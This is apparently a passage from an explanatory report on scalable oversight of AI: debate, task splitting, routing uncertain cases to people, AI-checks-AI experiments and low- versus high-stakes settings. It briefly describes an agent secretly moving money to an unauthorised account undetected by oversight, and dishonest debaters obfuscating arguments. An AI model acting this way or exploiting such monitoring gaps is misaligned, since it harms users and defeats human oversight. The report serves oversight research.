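Debate also depends on whether the honest side can show the judge where the other side went wrong. In many early successes, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too, so some of that advantage came from finding evidence rather than better reasoning. A dishonest debater may also build an argument too complicated for the judge to evaluate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a form of debate to deal with such arguments, but the work is theoretical.

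### Breaking a task into parts

Many people who couldn't say whether a 300-page review of a merger is right could still check whether one clause limits liability. Two proposals from 2018, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, apply this idea by splitting a hard evaluation into simpler ones that people can supervise, then recombining the answers (*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, 2026). AI systems trained on the simpler questions can help people evaluate harder ones, and the process can repeat.

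The person still has to judge the parts, and someone has to split the task sensibly. If a job is split into 14 questions that take three minutes each, checking them all takes 42 minutes, only three minutes less than the review in the running example. If the person judges each part correctly 98% of the time and the mistakes are independent, they get all 14 right only 75% of the time. Splitting a task saves time mainly if the AI can safely answer most of the parts.

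When a task is split up, some parts may still be difficult to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to a safety claim, which experts can disagree about. The paper argues that splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

Splitting a task badly into smaller questions can leave out the one that matters. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people and AI had to judge a record of an agent that secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The system split the job into 14 questions, on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment verification, but none was about whether the agent was behaving suspiciously. The AI answered all 14 with high confidence and passed none to a person.

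In the same study, splitting a set of difficult science questions reduced accuracy to 8.3%, compared with 50% without splitting and 33.3% for the AI alone. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only twelve questions, so their size means little. The more important finding is that the question about suspicious behaviour was missing, because a reviewer could have checked all 14 answers and approved every one.

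In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version that gives people the parts the AI is unsure about. On questions about different cultures, the AI filled in 96% of the parts in advance. In 86.5% of sessions, it left the person nothing to answer, so people mostly reviewed the AI's answers instead of contributing their own.

### People judge what the AI is unsure about

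A company can also divide whole cases between AI and people according to how confident the AI is, instead of splitting each task. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. An AI rater made 50 attempts to judge whether each sentence was accurate, searching the web each time. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave the most common verdict.

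People rated the 280 sentences on which that share was 62% or less. The AI was right on 60.5% of those sentences, and a majority vote of people was right on 71.3%. The table also gives rough estimates of human time, based on 5.5 ratings per sentence and people's pace in the experiments.

| Who rates | Accuracy on all sentences | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| People rate everything | 80.6% | 420 hours |
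| AI rates everything | 87.7% | None |
| People rate the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% | About 100 hours |
| The same, with evidence found by the AI | 91.3% | About 100 hours |

Having people rate every sentence was the slowest arrangement and the least accurate. Having them rate only the uncertain sentences took about a quarter of the time and was more accurate than the AI alone, but each additional correct verdict required more than three hours of human work. Showing people the AI's evidence reduced that to about an hour and a half. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it did well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on a new set.

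Showing people search results and quotations helped them when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but made their judgments significantly worse when it was wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a person who gets a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI, which cancels the benefit of having a person there.

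The benefit of the evidence also disappeared with practice. In a later round, individual raters working without help were 82.7% accurate, up from 75.1%. The evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. A company that tests an assistant on new staff should therefore test it again a few months later.

A larger follow-up by Shi and colleagues was less encouraging. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items across eight kinds of work, including spotting unsafe plans and deceptive answers. A vote of three people was right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. They made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78% of the time.

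None of the methods came close to that. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing of people with AI. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, average accuracy was 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. Some combinations did well, but confidence scores were often a poor guide to whether the AI or the people were right.

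Assistance also made people repeat the AI's mistakes. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% after they saw three candidate answers from the model. Help improved their accuracy on questions that Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy barely changed. An employer who measured only overall accuracy would not notice that reviewers were correcting the AI less often.

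The two studies differ in ways that may explain their results. Jain and colleagues tested one task, with an AI whose confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. Shi and colleagues applied the same rule to very different tasks, which they chose to be difficult for current models. Dividing the work by confidence is most promising for a service that does one kind of job and can test its confidence scores on its own cases.

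### Can weaker overseers keep up?

An assistant that helps people supervise today's AI may not help them supervise more capable AI. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of oversight changes with the gap in ability between the overseer and its opponent in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or see through an opponent, and rated the models using Elo, the rating system used in chess. A gap of 400 points means the weaker player should win about one game in eleven.

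Across a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated rate of successful oversight was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. The debate rate is close to the 50% that a judge would get by picking at random. Oversight succeeded less often as the gap widened.

These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Smaller gaps between models make each check easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of three stages works 90% of the time, all three succeed only 73% of the time.

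In debates on a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. If that holds, improving the judge is worthwhile even as the debaters improve. But human judges do not improve with each new generation of models, so the gains would have to come from better assistance.

The overseers in this study were AI models, the games were simplified, and the models are now old, so the exact percentages are poor predictors of results in any real service. The more useful lesson is that a test of oversight remains informative only while the overseen system stays about as capable as it was in the test.

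### When an AI checks an AI

A company could also leave most of the checking to another AI. Lijo tested this in October 2026 with short financial briefs, each containing nine figures about three companies. Each brief had either no error or one planted wrong figure. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one figure at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours lost, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

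Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate in 120 reviews, and in 96% of these the reviewer checked either all nine figures or none. When 2% of briefs were wrong, it usually checked nothing, and at 10% or more it always checked everything. This roughly follows the all-or-none rule for identical cases, although partial checks had some value here. In a separate test, a reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors when limited to one lookup and 48% when allowed three.

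In the test mentioned earlier, the instructions gave the error rate as 3% when it was actually 30%. The reviewer let wrong figures through in 22.5% of the 40 briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate, and made no lookups in 29 of the 40. By the time values in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per brief but lost 135.

Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% figure as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing. Requiring a lookup for every figure would probably have worked better, because the reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it.

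Adding a reviewer can also bring no benefit. Lijo compared a cheaper model's drafts, checked by Sonnet, with drafts that Sonnet wrote alone. Using both models more than tripled the time and was 2.2 times as expensive. Neither arrangement let an error through, and the cheaper model made no mistakes for the reviewer to catch. The result could differ on work with more errors.

The experiment had 540 sessions and tested only one reviewer model on one task, so other models may behave differently. It would have cost about $9 at list prices, or less than two cents a session. At that price, a company can afford to have an AI check everything, even if it needs a person to look at the results.

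### Mistakes that both AIs make

Using a second AI to check the first adds little protection if both have the same blind spots. Suppose the first AI gets 5% of outputs wrong. If the checker catches 80% of those errors, 1% of outputs are still wrong. If it catches only 40% because both models misapply the same accounting rule, 3% are still wrong. Testing the checker with planted errors may not reveal the difference, because the person who plants them probably won't choose the ones that both models would make.

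Shi and colleagues measured how much the mistakes of people and models overlap, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The errors of Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for people and a model. Someone who always knew which source to trust could reach at most 74.9% accuracy with the two models, compared with 78–79% with people and one of the models. A second model from another company therefore adds something, but people add more, even when they are no more accurate.

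Defenders of AI checking can reply that a company can measure shared blind spots. It could have people audit a random sample of the outputs the AI checker approved. If 300 approved outputs contain no errors, probably fewer than 1% of all approved outputs are wrong, even if the two models share blind spots. If the auditors find errors, they can look for a pattern and write a rule for it.

Comparing two AI checkers takes less work but is less reliable. Suppose one finds 40 errors and the other 30, with 24 on both lists. Together they have found 46 different errors. If their chances of finding an error are independent, there should be about 50 in total (40 × 30 ÷ 24), so about four remain. If the checkers tend to miss the same errors, their lists overlap more than they otherwise would, and the estimate of what remains is too low. The estimate also leaves out errors that neither checker can find.

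The reply is therefore convincing if people can recognise errors by studying the output. The auditors should reach their own verdict before they see the AI's, since its answers can lead them to repeat its mistakes. On tasks that people can't judge even with plenty of time, an audit needs other evidence, such as a laboratory test or what happens to the patient. Until that evidence arrives, nobody can tell how many errors the two models have missed.

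### When one failure is too many

All of these methods let some errors through, and whether that is acceptable depends partly on how much damage a single error can do. Paul Christiano, who wrote the 2016 paper with Amodei and colleagues, calls a setting *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much. Results there depend on the AI's average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. In a *high-stakes* setting, a single failure can do unacceptable damage before anyone can correct the system.

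In a low-stakes setting, developers don't need to foresee every situation. If customers start asking a new kind of question and the AI answers badly, people can judge some of those answers and retrain the AI. It does poorly for a while, but the total loss stays small.

Christiano makes this precise with three quantities. Let ρ be the most that one decision can lose, k the number of decisions the AI makes before it can learn from the first, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an AI that does what people want, within a constant multiple of

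ρ × k × √T

Suppose one decision can lose at most $1, retraining takes effect after 100 decisions, and the constant is 1. After 10,000 decisions, the limit is $10,000, or $1 per decision, which is no better than the worst case. After a million decisions, it is $100,000, or 10 cents per decision. The limit per decision keeps falling because √T grows more slowly than T. If one decision could lose $1 million, the limit after a million decisions would be $100 billion, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

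Mathematicians have proved such limits for simpler learning problems. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks, but nobody has proved it in general. The argument also assumes the feedback is right. If people can't tell a good answer from a bad one, retraining repeats the mistake, and a long series of small decisions can still end badly. Critiques and debate are therefore useful even in low-stakes settings.

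The distinction between low and high stakes limits how much protection sampling can offer, even in theory. When stakes are low, checking a random 5% of outputs can be enough, because people can correct the errors it reveals before the losses add up. When a single output could be disastrous, a 5% check has at most a 5% chance of stopping it, even if reviewers never miss an error and check outputs before they take effect.

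A long clean record doesn't remove this limit. To claim with 95% confidence that disasters happen less than once in a million decisions, reviewers would need to check about three million decisions and find no disasters. At two minutes each, that would take 100,000 hours. High-stakes decisions need protection that works on the first failure, such as a reliable trigger, approval in advance or restrictions on what the AI can do.

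Whether a decision is high-stakes also depends on whose losses are counted. One wrongly renewed blood thinner may barely change the average loss for a company that renews thousands of prescriptions, but it could seriously harm the patient with the ulcer, and retraining the model next week will not help that patient.

An organisation can sometimes lower the stakes without improving the AI. If a large retailer limits how much an AI refund service can pay out each day, the service may be low-stakes, because the retailer can review a sample of refunds and recover from a bad day. The same software would be high-stakes if it had access to the retailer's main bank account, even with the same error rate.
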